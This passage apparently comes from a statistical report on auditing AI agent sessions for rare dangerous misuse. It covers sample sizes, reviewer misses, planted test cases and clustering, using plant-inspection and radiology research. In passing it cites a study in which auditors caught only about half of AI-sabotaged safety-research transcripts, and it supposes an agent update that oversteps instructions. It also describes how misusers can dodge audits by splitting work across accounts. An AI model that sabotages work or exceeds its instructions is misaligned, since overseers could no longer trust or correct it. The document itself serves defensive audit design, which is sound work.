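A rule that made every provider read the same percentage of sessions would give very uneven results. Suppose the percentage is 0.3%, and 1 session in 10,000 is dangerous at every provider. The invented provider has a 95% chance of catching at least one dangerous session. A small provider with 100,000 sessions a month reads 300 of them and has a 3% chance of catching any of its 10 dangerous sessions. A large provider with a billion sessions reads 3 million, about 100 times as many as it needs for a 95% chance. To reach the same chance, the small provider would have to read about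 26,000 sessions, nearly as many as the large one needs. The IPPC warns plant inspectors about fixed percentages for the same reason.

A rule that fixes the base rate would give every provider the same detection probability, but it would let more dangerous sessions go unnoticed at large providers. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the audit is designed to catch dangerous use once it reaches 10 sessions at the small provider, but 100,000 at the giant. IPPC recognises the same problem, since a larger shipment with the same infestation rate brings more pests into a country. It suggests that inspectors who care about the number of pests set the limit as a number per shipment.

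For serious misuse of AI, a number seems the better choice, because ten sessions of weapons work are as dangerous at a large provider as at a small one. The drawback is that auditing gets harder as harmless traffic grows. If the invented provider grew tenfold while the weapons work stayed at 10 sessions, the auditor would have to read 26 million sessions a month instead of 2.6 million.

### What a clean audit proves

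Suppose the auditor reads 30,000 sessions and finds nothing dangerous. This puts an upper limit on the base rate of dangerous sessions, though it doesn't show that the rate is zero. The limit is the highest base rate at which a clean sample would still have at least a 5% chance. For a sample of *n* sessions, solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for the rate *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For 30,000 sessions the limit is 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 of the month's 10 million sessions.

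That is the same 1,000 the auditor planned for, because the rule of three comes from solving the sample-size formula for the rate of dangerous sessions. A clean audit can't rule out a smaller number than the one it was large enough to catch. If the sample contains one dangerous session, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 1,600 in the month. When the auditor reads a large share of all sessions, the rule of three sets the limit too high, and the formula with *d* gives a lower one.

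The limit holds only if the auditor fixes the rules in advance. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make this a condition of every guarantee in their paper. An auditor who finds two borderline sessions and then narrows the definition of "dangerous" until neither counts can't claim the limit that a clean sample would give. The auditor also can't draw again in the hope of a different result, which IPPC calls unacceptable if the first sample was drawn correctly.

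The limit means that if there had been 1,000 or more dangerous sessions, at most 5% of such audits would have found none. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that there were fewer than 1,000. To calculate that chance for this particular month, the auditor must also estimate how likely the various numbers were before the audit, then update those estimates by Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the prior odds between two possibilities by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one possibility divided by its probability under the other.

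Suppose the auditor thinks there are either 1,000 dangerous sessions or 10. A random sample of 30,000 sessions has a 5% chance of containing no dangerous ones in the first case and a 97% chance in the second, so a clean sample multiplies the odds in favour of 10 by about 20. If the auditor began with even odds, the probability of 1,000 falls from 50% to about 5%. With the same clean sample and the same 95% limit, an auditor who began 90% sure that there were 1,000 would still give that a probability of about 32%.

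It is much harder to tell 10 dangerous sessions from none. A harmless month always gives a clean sample, but a month with 10 dangerous sessions also gives one 97% of the time. After a clean sample, an auditor who started at 50% would still put the chance of 10 dangerous sessions at 49%. If the choice were between 100 dangerous sessions and none, the chance of 100 would fall from 50% to about 43%.

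The rule of three gives a 95% probability if we assume beforehand that every base rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Few people who have looked at agent traffic would accept this assumption, since it implies a 99% chance that more than 1 session in 100 is dangerous.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests, in which testers send a model prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The paper compares two possible harm rates, one the developer would find too high and another half as large, and calculates how far a test with no harmful answers should shift the odds between them. One widely used test has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 harmless answers give a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which lowers a 50% belief in the higher rate to 43%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass the test 59% of the time.

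The same test is more informative about more common harms. If the two harm rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean answers shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. A tester needs 298 prompts to keep the chance of passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%, and six of the eight test sets that Kaur examined had at least that many. For a 0.1% harm rate, the tester needs about 3,000 prompts, but the largest set had 2,100. Kaur therefore concludes that such tests have some value and asks developers to state the upper limit on the harm rate that a clean result supports. For 520 prompts, that limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

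Even a test of 100,000 independent prompts is too small for very rare harms. If the harm rate is below about 1 in 70,000, a clean result can't shift the odds by a factor of two. At the invented provider, that rate would mean about 140 dangerous sessions a month. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of harm is that rare, because nobody has reliable figures, but argues that if one is, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger tests.

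How far a clean result needs to shift the odds depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts at even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. That regulator should require a hundredfold shift, which takes 914 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1% and about 92,000 when it is 1 in 10,000. To tell 10 dangerous sessions from 5 by the same standard, an auditor of the invented provider would need a clean sample of about 6 million sessions.

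These sample sizes are larger than those needed to tell 1,000 dangerous sessions from 10, because a rate is harder to distinguish from half that rate than from a hundredth of it. Kaur's comparison applies when a developer claims to have halved a risk. An auditor who only wants to know whether dangerous use is widespread can use a smaller sample.

When harm is rare, finding a case is usually more informative than finding none. In the 520-prompt test comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a single harmful answer would raise belief in the higher rate from 50% to 61%, a larger change than a clean result would produce. Kaur puts the harm rate at which the two results are equally informative at about 1 in 750. If the question is whether any dangerous use exists at all, one confirmed session is enough to show that it does, but a clean sample can't rule it out unless it covers the whole population.

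### Catching a case and estimating a rate

Estimating the number of dangerous sessions takes a much larger sample than catching one, because the number found varies from one sample to the next. If samples contain *k* dangerous sessions on average, the count typically varies by about the square root of *k*, and 95% of samples fall within about twice that distance of the average. With an average of 100, the count will usually be between 80 and 120, an error of up to 20%. With an average of 3, it could easily be 1 or 6.

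An auditor who wants an estimate to within 20% therefore needs about 100 dangerous sessions in the sample, or 96 by the more exact calculation. If the month contains 1,000 dangerous sessions, finding 96 takes about 960,000 sessions, 32 times as many as catching one. The true requirement is nearer 880,000, because a sample drawn without replacement varies slightly less when it covers a sizable share of the population. If the month contains only 100 dangerous sessions, the auditor has to read about half of all sessions, and if it contains 10, about nine-tenths.

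Comparing two rates also requires a large sample. Kaur calculates that a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,700 prompts before the change and another 3,700 after it. Each of those samples is more than ten times the 298 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate. By the same method, an auditor of the invented provider would need about 370,000 sessions in each of two months to show that a new safeguard had cut dangerous sessions from 1,000 to 500. An auditor who could review only 30,000 sessions could truthfully report finding at least one dangerous session in each month and still have very little idea whether the safeguard worked.

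### Why 17 audits can be enough elsewhere

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for the staff of AI laboratories. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits are enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. This calculation uses the binomial formula and assumes that an audit always detects failing work. Each audit then has a 75% chance of a pass, and the chance that all 17 pass is 0.75^17, or about 0.75%. Nine audits would give a 90% chance of finding a failure, and three would give a better than even chance.

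Under the proposal, auditors would count each failure and then examine the laboratory more closely. The laboratory would have to stop releasing anything that depends on the affected work until its staff could explain it. Seventeen audits a quarter is a reasonable number for this purpose, even though each involves a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes and a good deal of preparation.

If 1,000 of the invented provider's sessions were dangerous, an auditor who read 17 sessions would have a 0.17% chance of catching at least one. A 99% chance would require reading about 46,000 sessions, or 3.69 million if only 10 were dangerous. The formula is the same, but the base rate has fallen from 1 in 4 to 1 in 10,000 in the first case and 1 in a million in the second.

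The two audits also look for different kinds of problem. Bodkin and colleagues mainly worry about a systematic loss of understanding, which would affect much of a laboratory's work at once. If staff cannot explain one piece of work, they probably cannot explain others, so any one failure is evidence of the wider problem. Rare misuse is seldom widespread in this way. Finding one fraudster's session may lead the auditor to the rest of that account, but it reveals little about someone else's work on a weapon. A laboratory audit can therefore succeed even if it misses most of the failures, whereas any dangerous project that a customer audit misses may go on to cause harm.

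Random audits of AI sessions are most like the comprehension example when the model itself is at fault. If an update makes an agent overstep its instructions in 1 session out of 100, a provider that reads 459 randomly chosen sessions has a 99% chance of seeing it happen at least once. The provider can then learn something about the other cases from one confirmed case.

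## Correcting for reviewers who miss cases and raise false alarms

Reviewers sometimes pass a dangerous session as harmless or mark a harmless one as dangerous. Sensitivity is the chance that a reviewer recognises a dangerous session when reading it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that a reviewer marks as dangerous. The sample sizes so far assume a sensitivity of 100% and ignore false alarms.

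To find a particular dangerous session, the auditor must draw it, which has a chance of *n*/*N*, and the reviewer must then recognise it, which has a chance of *s*, the sensitivity. The chance of both is *sn*/*N*, so the chance of missing all *d* dangerous sessions is:

(1 − *sn*/*N*)^*d*

This is the earlier formula with *sn* in place of *n*. If reviewers with 80% sensitivity read 30,000 sessions, they do as well as perfect reviewers who read 24,000, and their chance of catching at least one of 1,000 dangerous sessions is 91% instead of 95%. To get back to 95%, the auditor divides the original sample size by the sensitivity.

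| Dangerous sessions in the month | Sample for a 95% chance, perfect reviewers | 80% sensitivity | 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 37,000 | 60,000 |
| 100 | 295,000 | 369,000 | 590,000 |
| 10 | 2.59 million | 3.24 million | 5.18 million |
| 1 | 9.5 million | Impossible (80% at most) | Impossible (50% at most) |

At 80% sensitivity, the share of sessions an auditor must read for a 95% chance of catching at least one dangerous session rises from 2.95% to 3.7% if 100 are dangerous, and from 26% to 32% if 10 are. If only one is dangerous, even reading every session gives only an 80% chance of catching it. If two are dangerous, the auditor must read 97% of the month's sessions to reach 95%.

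When reviewers miss cases, an audit that finds nothing also leaves a higher upper limit on dangerous use. If reviewers with 80% sensitivity find nothing in 30,000 sessions, the upper limit on dangerous sessions in the month is about 1,250, instead of the 1,000 it would be if they caught every case.

### Misses that repeat themselves

The formula assumes that missing one dangerous session does not make a reviewer more likely to miss the next, which may be wrong. Suppose all 10 dangerous sessions belong to one person, who gives the same innocent explanation each time. There is an 80% chance that reviewers see through the explanation and recognise every dangerous session they read, and a 20% chance that they believe it every time. The sensitivity for any one session is still 80%, but the chance of catching this person is now 0.8 × [1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^10], which cannot exceed 80%.

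| Share of sessions read | Chance of catching at least one of 10, independent misses | Chance if one disguise covers all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 52% |
| 32% | 95% | 78% |
| 50% | 99% | 80% |
| 100% | Almost 100% | 80% |

The difference hardly matters for small samples, where the main problem is drawing a dangerous session at all. It matters a great deal to an auditor who has paid for 3.24 million readings and believes that they give a 95% chance of catching a dangerous session. The calculation that treats misses as independent is safer when unrelated people produce the sessions and disguise them in different ways. If reviewers always recognise 8 of the 10 sessions and never recognise the other 2, the auditor needs to read 31% of the total, about the same as before.

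Experiments on visual search give some idea of how often misses repeat. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, had people look for a letter T among similar-looking Ls and showed them each display twice, usually far apart. In one condition, people missed the T 41% of the time on the first showing and 36% on the second. They would have missed it both times in 15% of displays if the misses were independent, and in 36% if every T missed on the second showing had also been missed on the first. They actually missed it both times in 20% of displays, so most of the misses were random.

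Searchers are more likely to miss the same target twice when it is camouflaged. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) used displays with two Ts and showed each display twice. When both Ts were easy to see, 22 participants missed a T on both showings in 4.8% of displays, about what chance would produce. When one was faint, the figure was 17.8%, and the excess came from people missing the same T twice, especially the faint one. Repeated misses are probably more common in session review because someone misusing an agent, unlike anyone in these experiments, can pick a disguise and keep using it for as long as it seems to work. However, reading a long record is a different task from scanning an image.

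### Rare targets are easier to miss

Sensitivity may depend on the base rate, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in images made of overlapping, half-transparent photographs, a rough imitation of baggage screening. According to a summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did.

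Some of this may be habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who almost always answer "absent" can start to give that answer too quickly. But professionals show the effect in their ordinary work too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread them over nine months so that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The service's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

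The two settings differed in the share of cancers, but also in that the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues reply that people should, if anything, try harder when they think the patients are real. The radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the later session. This fits the idea that they had become more willing to report a cancer, although the difference could be due to chance.

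Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) also found the effect in airport staff, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners checked five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs, and only the fourth set contained many of them. They did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again.

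The data with the lowest base rates come from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players of a phone game have little reason to be thorough, but if session reviewers did as badly as players did on the rarest items, an auditor looking for 10 dangerous sessions would have to read 96% of all sessions instead of 26%.

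*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. This is fairly good news for auditors, who can tell reviewers to mark sessions on weaker suspicion and accept more false alarms. Published results may also exaggerate the increase in reluctance, since the larger studies found smaller shifts. But most of the experiments put a target in 2% to 5% of the images and few went below 1%, while even 1,000 dangerous sessions a month would be only 0.01% of the invented provider's total.

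Feedback also affects how reviewers judge rare cases. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards reporting nothing when they were told after every answer whether they were right. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and widened their idea of a category as it became rarer. A session reviewer who sees nothing dangerous for weeks, and never learns the truth about borderline cases, could start to miss more dangerous sessions or raise more false alarms.

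An auditor therefore shouldn't measure sensitivity on a test set in which half the sessions are dangerous. If reviewers behaved like the radiologists, they would catch 88% of the dangerous sessions in such a test, and the auditor would plan to read 29% of sessions to catch one of 10. At the radiologists' clinical sensitivity of 70%, the auditor would need to read 37%.

### False alarms and second review

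Suppose 100 of the month's sessions are dangerous, and reviewers with a false positive rate of 0.1% read a sample of 295,000. The sample contains about three dangerous sessions, and the reviewers recognise two or three of them. They also wrongly mark about 295 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the marked sessions is dangerous. The share is this low because there are 100,000 harmless sessions for every dangerous one. If only 10 sessions are dangerous and reviewers read 2.59 million, they find about two dangerous sessions and raise about 2,600 false alarms.

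A false positive rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), auditors caught 51% of the sabotaged transcripts and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones at one threshold of suspicion. At a lower threshold, they caught 82% of the sabotaged transcripts and wrongly flagged 73% of the honest ones. With a false positive rate of 31%, reviewers would wrongly flag about 91,000 of the 295,000 sessions.

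The usual remedy is second review, in which a more experienced reviewer reads every marked session. Suppose this reviewer recognises 95% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms. The 2% is higher than the 0.1% in the first review because these sessions have already looked suspicious to someone. About 6 of the 295 false alarms and two dangerous sessions remain, and the auditor can investigate these eight cases properly. Second review requires only about 300 extra readings. The low-prevalence effect may also be weaker, since nearly 1% of the marked sessions are dangerous, compared with 1 in 100,000 of all sessions.

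But a second review of marked sessions lowers the overall sensitivity, because both reviewers must mark a dangerous session for it to count. With sensitivities of 80% and 95%, the combined figure is 76%, and the sample for 100 dangerous sessions rises from 369,000 to 388,000. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) reports that second readers missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 screening cases. In 13 of them, an AI system acting as first reader had marked the cancer and the human dismissed it. In the other 32, the first reader had missed it too, so a second review of marked cases alone would not have helped.

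Another option is double reading, in which two people independently read every session and either can raise the alarm. If each has 80% sensitivity and their misses are independent, they both miss only 4% of dangerous sessions. The auditor then needs a sample of 307,000 sessions instead of 369,000, but reading each one twice takes about 615,000 readings. When dangerous use is rare, reviewers therefore use their time better by reading more sessions once than by reading fewer sessions twice. Double reading also produces more false alarms, because either reader can raise one.

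Double reading makes more sense when the auditor is already reading nearly everything. If the month has one dangerous session, a single reviewer can't reach a 95% chance of catching it, but two independent reviewers can if they both read 99% of the traffic. Double reading also exposes fewer sessions, though it may not reduce the total number of readings. The advantage shrinks when the same disguise fools both reviewers. Two copies of one AI model would probably miss many of the same cases, so a person and a model may make a better pair. Wolfe and colleagues suggest using AI as a second reader for radiologists, provided most errors are random.

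### Planting known cases

An auditor can't work out sensitivity from the audit's own results, because nobody knows how many dangerous sessions the reviewers missed. To measure it, the auditor can plant sessions known to be dangerous, such as copies of confirmed past cases or sessions staged by staff, and count how many the reviewers mark. Evans and colleagues tested radiologists with planted cases and suggest making this a routine check on screening services. The radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it, so the test led to no unnecessary follow-up.

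Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious guns and explosives to X-ray images of real bags, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Screeners who spot a fake learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly score is too low must take more training.

A small number of planted cases gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If reviewers mark 40 out of 50, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. A cautious auditor would plan for 67%, which means reading 440,000 sessions instead of 369,000 to catch one of 100 dangerous sessions. With 400 planted cases and the same success rate, the interval narrows to between 76% and 84%. But planting too many may make reviewers more alert than they would normally be. In a sample of 30,000 sessions with three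 real dangerous ones, 50 planted ones make dangerous sessions nearly 18 times as common.

The greater difficulty is that planted cases measure sensitivity only to the kinds of misuse they include. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people searched for two letters, but the planted cases contained only one of them. People got better at finding that letter but not the other. If an auditor plants only crude fraud, reviewers may score well even though they would miss careful work on a weapon. It would be better to plant several kinds of misuse, with disguises of varying quality, and calculate sensitivity separately for each. Even then, the planted cases can't include a disguise that the auditor hasn't thought of.

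The results also depend on who runs the test. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that some US airports failed to submit complete Threat Image Projection data in each of the six years it examined. In a separate programme, role players tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. The agency in charge concluded that the pass rates probably overstated the screeners' performance, and hired a contractor to run independent tests. An AI provider that plants its own cases has a similar incentive to choose easy ones, because high sensitivity justifies a smaller sample.

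Planting cases might also raise reviewers' sensitivity, though the case for using them this way is weaker than the case for using them to measure sensitivity. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, people found 75.6% of rare targets when the researchers mixed in planted ones with feedback, compared with 68.0% without them, and raised no more false alarms. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading. CREST's *What Improves People’s Ability to Detect Rare Targets* warns that planted threat images may not yet look real enough to make threats seem more common.

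### The privacy cost of each find

One way to measure how much an audit intrudes on privacy is to count the harmless sessions that reviewers read for every dangerous one they find. On average this is (*N* − *d*)/(*sd*), or 125,000 at the invented provider if 100 sessions are dangerous and sensitivity is 80%. Wrongly marking a harmless session as dangerous also harms the user, because someone then reads their work again with suspicion. The table uses the same 80% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

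| Dangerous sessions in the month | Harmless sessions read per find | Harmless sessions wrongly marked per find |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12,500 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 125,000 | 125 |
| 10 | 1.25 million | 1,250 |

The sample size does not appear in the formula because halving it halves both the number of people exposed and the number of dangerous sessions found, leaving their ratio unchanged. For comparison, if 0.3% of women at a screening service have cancer and radiologists miss 30% of the cancers, they read about 475 healthy women's mammograms for each cancer they find. Those women chose to be screened and may benefit from the result, while most users of an agent get no direct benefit from having a stranger read their sessions.

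Better reviewers only slightly reduce the number of harmless sessions that must be read to find one dangerous session. Double reading, which raises sensitivity from 80% to 96%, cuts that number from 125,000 to about 104,000, but two people have to read each session. A much larger reduction requires some prior sign of which sessions are dangerous, such as a classifier's score.

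## Choosing whether to sample sessions, accounts or periods

Dangerous use can be concentrated in two ways. There may be fewer dangerous sessions, such as 10 in a month instead of 100, which can happen when actors use as few as they can. Or the same 100 sessions may fall within a few accounts or a few days, which is called clustering. Clustering doesn't change the chance that a random sample of sessions will include a dangerous one. An auditor who reads a random 1% of the invented provider's sessions has a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 dangerous sessions, whether or not they are clustered. If there are only 10 dangerous sessions, the chance falls to 10%.

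Clustering matters if the auditor draws whole accounts. Suppose one auditor reads 100,000 sessions drawn at random, and another draws 5,000 of the 500,000 accounts and reads all 20 sessions in each. Both read 1% of the month's sessions.

| Where the 100 dangerous sessions are | Chance of catching one, 1% of sessions | Chance of catching one, 1% of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of 100 accounts | 63% | 63% |
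| Twenty in each of 5 accounts | 63% | 5% |

The first auditor has 100 separate 1% chances of finding misuse in each row. The second has 100 chances in the top row but only five in the bottom row, one for each misused account. To have a 95% chance of finding misuse in the bottom row, the second auditor would have to read 45% of all accounts, or about 4.5 million sessions, while the first would have to read 295,000 sessions.

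On average, both auditors find one dangerous session. But in the bottom row, the second auditor finds nothing in about 19 audits out of 20 and finds 20 dangerous sessions in the remaining one. Scaled up to the whole month, those results give estimates of zero and 2,000, when the true number is 100. *Effects of aggregation on the probability of detecting infestations* (Barron, 2006) found the same problem in simulated inspections of fresh produce. When inspectors examined whole cartons, more clustering made them less likely to find an infestation and led them to underestimate its extent.

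Sampling whole periods has the same weakness. If all 100 dangerous sessions fall in one week of a four-week month, an auditor who reads all 2.5 million sessions from one randomly chosen week has a 25% chance of catching any. A random sample of 2.5 million sessions from the whole month would almost certainly include a dangerous one. The sessions could be concentrated this way even if the actor didn't know about the audit, and an actor who timed the work around it could lower the chance of being caught further.

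### The chance of catching one particular actor

The 63% is the chance of catching at least one actor. If reviewers make no mistakes, the chance of catching a particular actor with *k* dangerous sessions is 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*, by the earlier formula.

| Dangerous sessions run by the actor | Chance of being caught, 0.3% of sessions read | Chance of being caught, 1% of sessions read |
|---|---|---|
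| 1 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 5% |
| 20 | 6% | 18% |
| 50 | 14% | 39% |
| 298 | 59% | 95% |

When the same number of dangerous sessions comes from fewer actors, each actor has more of them and is easier to catch. Finding one session also reveals more, because the auditor can then read the rest of the account. If the month's 100 dangerous sessions are split evenly among five accounts, finding one leads the auditor to all 20 in that account.

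The table applies whether the actor uses one account or many. At the invented provider, an actor would need at least 15 accounts to run 298 sessions. The auditor would very probably find one of those sessions, but would then have to connect its account to the actor's other accounts, of which there would be at least 14.

### Drawing accounts first and then sessions

In two-stage sampling, the auditor draws some accounts at random, then some sessions from each. Inspectors of goods often work this way because opening a box takes much more work than looking at a second item in it. Auditors of AI sessions might also save time, since a reviewer who knows what a customer normally does can probably read that customer's other sessions faster.

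The chance of catching dangerous use depends on how the auditor divides the work between the two stages. In each plan in the table, the auditor reads 100,000 sessions.

| Accounts drawn | Sessions read in each | 100 accounts with 1 dangerous session | 10 accounts with 10 | 5 accounts with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20 | 63% | 10% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 5 | 63% | 33% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 65% | 67% |

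Reading one session from each of many accounts does slightly better than the 63% of a simple random sample, because the auditor never reads two sessions from the same account. NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual from the North American plant protection body, says that inspectors who take one item from each randomly chosen box need no extra items to allow for clustering. Sorting the sessions by account and taking every hundredth one from a random start has much the same effect. NAPPO recommends this systematic sampling for clustered pests, but IPPC warns that it can mislead if the pests follow a pattern that repeats at a similar interval.

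Planning a two-stage audit requires two assumptions instead of one. Ausvet's online calculator for animal disease surveys requires the share of herds or other groups that are infected and the share of animals infected within such a group. An auditor would also have to guess how many accounts contain dangerous sessions and how many such sessions each of those accounts contains. The second guess matters a good deal. When an audit samples five sessions from each of 20,000 accounts, the chance of catching at least one of 100 dangerous sessions is 63% if they are spread across 100 accounts and 18% if they are in five.

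Dangerous sessions may also cluster in one of a provider's products. NAPPO describes a shipment with 20,000 items from one supplier and 40,000 from another. Inspectors can split a single sample of 600 into 200 and 400, but they must treat the whole shipment if they find a pest in either part. The auditor can likewise split 30,000 sessions between two products in proportion to their traffic. This keeps a 95% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 dangerous sessions, even if all of them are in the smaller product. But if that product has a third of the traffic, finding no dangerous sessions limits its base rate only to about 1 in 3,300, not 1 in 10,000.

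### How plant inspectors allow for clumped pests

Pests clump together in fields, and growers often pack fruit where they pick it, so the infested pieces can end up in a few boxes. NAPPO points out that a simple random sample of individual items keeps its stated chance of detection whether or not the pests are clumped. IPPC and EPPO's *Sampling of consignments for visual phytosanitary inspection* (2006), a European standard, are therefore wrong to state that clumping always lowers the chance of finding an infestation. Their correction for clumping applies only when inspectors open whole boxes and examine everything inside.

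That correction uses the beta-binomial model. The ordinary binomial formula treats every item as having the same chance *f* of being infested. In the beta-binomial model, the chance varies from box to box around an average of *f*, according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. A number θ measures how uneven the boxes are. At θ = 0 they are all alike, and as θ rises, more of the infested items lie together in fewer boxes. If each box holds *c* items and the inspector accepts a chance *b* of missing everything, the number of boxes to open is approximately:

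*m* = (θ/*f*) × ln(1/*b*) / ln(1 + *c*θ)

The standards include tables of sample sizes for evenly mixed shipments but only formulas for clumped ones. The table below applies the formula to a shipment packed in boxes of 30, with 0.5% of the items infested. The values of θ are field measurements that NAPPO quotes for a fungus in grape plants and a virus in tobacco.

| Clustering | θ | Boxes to open for a 95% chance | Items examined | Chance if the inspector opens only 20 boxes |
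|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 600 | 95% |
| Tobacco virus, lowest | 0.0056 | 22 | 660 | 94% |
| Grape fungus, lowest | 0.016 | 25 | 750 | 91% |
| Grape fungus, highest | 0.090 | 42 | 1,260 | 77% |
| Tobacco virus, highest | 0.123 | 48 | 1,440 | 72% |

IPPC says that clustering usually has little effect on the sample size. That holds for the weakly clustered pests here, but strong clustering more than doubles the number of items to examine. Misuse of AI could easily be more clustered than any plant disease, because someone who opens an account to commit fraud may use it for nothing else.

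Statisticians also use a simpler measure called the design effect. It is the number of times larger a sample of whole clusters must be to give as precise an estimate as a simple random sample. For clusters of *c* items, it is:

1 + (*c* − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if items in the same cluster are no more alike than any others and 1 if all items within each cluster are the same. It equals θ/(1 + θ). When dangerous sessions are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second session from the same account as a dangerous one is also dangerous.

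If the 100 dangerous sessions fill five accounts, ρ is almost 1 and the design effect is 20. A sample of whole accounts containing 100,000 sessions is then only as informative as 5,000 sessions drawn separately, so the chance of catching a dangerous session falls to 5%. If the 100 are split evenly among ten accounts, each dangerous session shares its account with 19 others, 9 of them dangerous, so ρ is about 0.47 and the design effect is 10.

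The design effect can overstate how many extra items an inspector needs to examine to find one pest. For the most clustered tobacco virus, the design effect is about 4.2, which would mean examining 2,500 items, while the beta-binomial formula gives 1,440. The difference comes from the few boxes with many infested items. These boxes make an estimate of the infestation rate much less precise, but they matter less to an inspector who can stop at the first pest. Detection depends on how many infested items the average infested box contains, which is about 2.4 here.

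Both corrections require knowing how clustered the problem is, and IPPC acknowledges that inspectors generally don't know this. In NAPPO's simulations, which sampled 600 items from each shipment, estimating clustering took more than 30 or 40 shipments. Clark, Barnes and Parsa (2024), in *Clustered and unclustered group testing for biosecurity*, studied inspections that test items in groups and concluded that inspectors effectively cannot estimate clustering within a group from the test results. They suggest trying several values to see how much the answer changes.

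An auditor of AI sessions would be in a worse position, because a sample with three dangerous sessions gives almost no information about how such sessions cluster. This is a strong practical argument for sampling sessions, since the auditor then doesn't need to know how the dangerous ones cluster.

### When the danger shows only in the whole account

The best argument for sampling accounts is that each step of a harmful plan may look innocent. For example, a user might ask an agent to list a company's finance staff in one session, draft a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice in another, and build a payment page in a third. Each request could be ordinary office work, but a reviewer who reads all three may recognise preparations for fraud.

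Reading an account's sessions together raises reviewers' sensitivity, but this may not make up for drawing fewer accounts. If reviewers always recognise the plan when they read a whole account, a 1% sample of accounts has a 5% chance of catching at least one of the five accounts with 20 dangerous sessions each. A 1% sample of sessions has the same chance if reviewers recognise just 1 in 20 of the dangerous sessions when they read them separately, and a 39% chance if they recognise half.

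More generally, if an account contains *k* dangerous sessions, reading whole accounts works better than sampling sessions only when the sensitivity to a single session is below about 1/*k* of the sensitivity to the whole account. This condition is hard to meet for long projects, because one careless step out of 20 reveals the plan to anyone who reads that step. But some plans may well meet it. If no single step is recognisable as dangerous, a session sample of any size will find nothing, so a clean result is not evidence that such plans are absent.

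Reviewers can get some of the benefit with less effort by sampling sessions and reading the rest of the account whenever a session seems slightly odd. Suppose they read 1% of sessions, find 30% of the dangerous ones odd enough to follow up, and recognise 90% of the plans once they see the whole account. Their chance of catching at least one of the five accounts is about 24%. If 2% of harmless sessions also seem odd, the follow-up adds about 38,000 readings to the original 100,000. This method would again miss a plan in which every step looks normal, because nothing would prompt the reviewer to read further.

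Actors can defeat whole-account reading by splitting the work between accounts. If an actor runs 20 sessions from one account, an auditor who samples 1% of accounts has a 1% chance of choosing it. If the actor runs one session from each of 20 accounts, the chance that the auditor reads at least one rises to 18%. But the auditor then sees a single step and must judge that session without the context of the others. A 1% sample of sessions has an 18% chance of including at least one of the 20 in either case.

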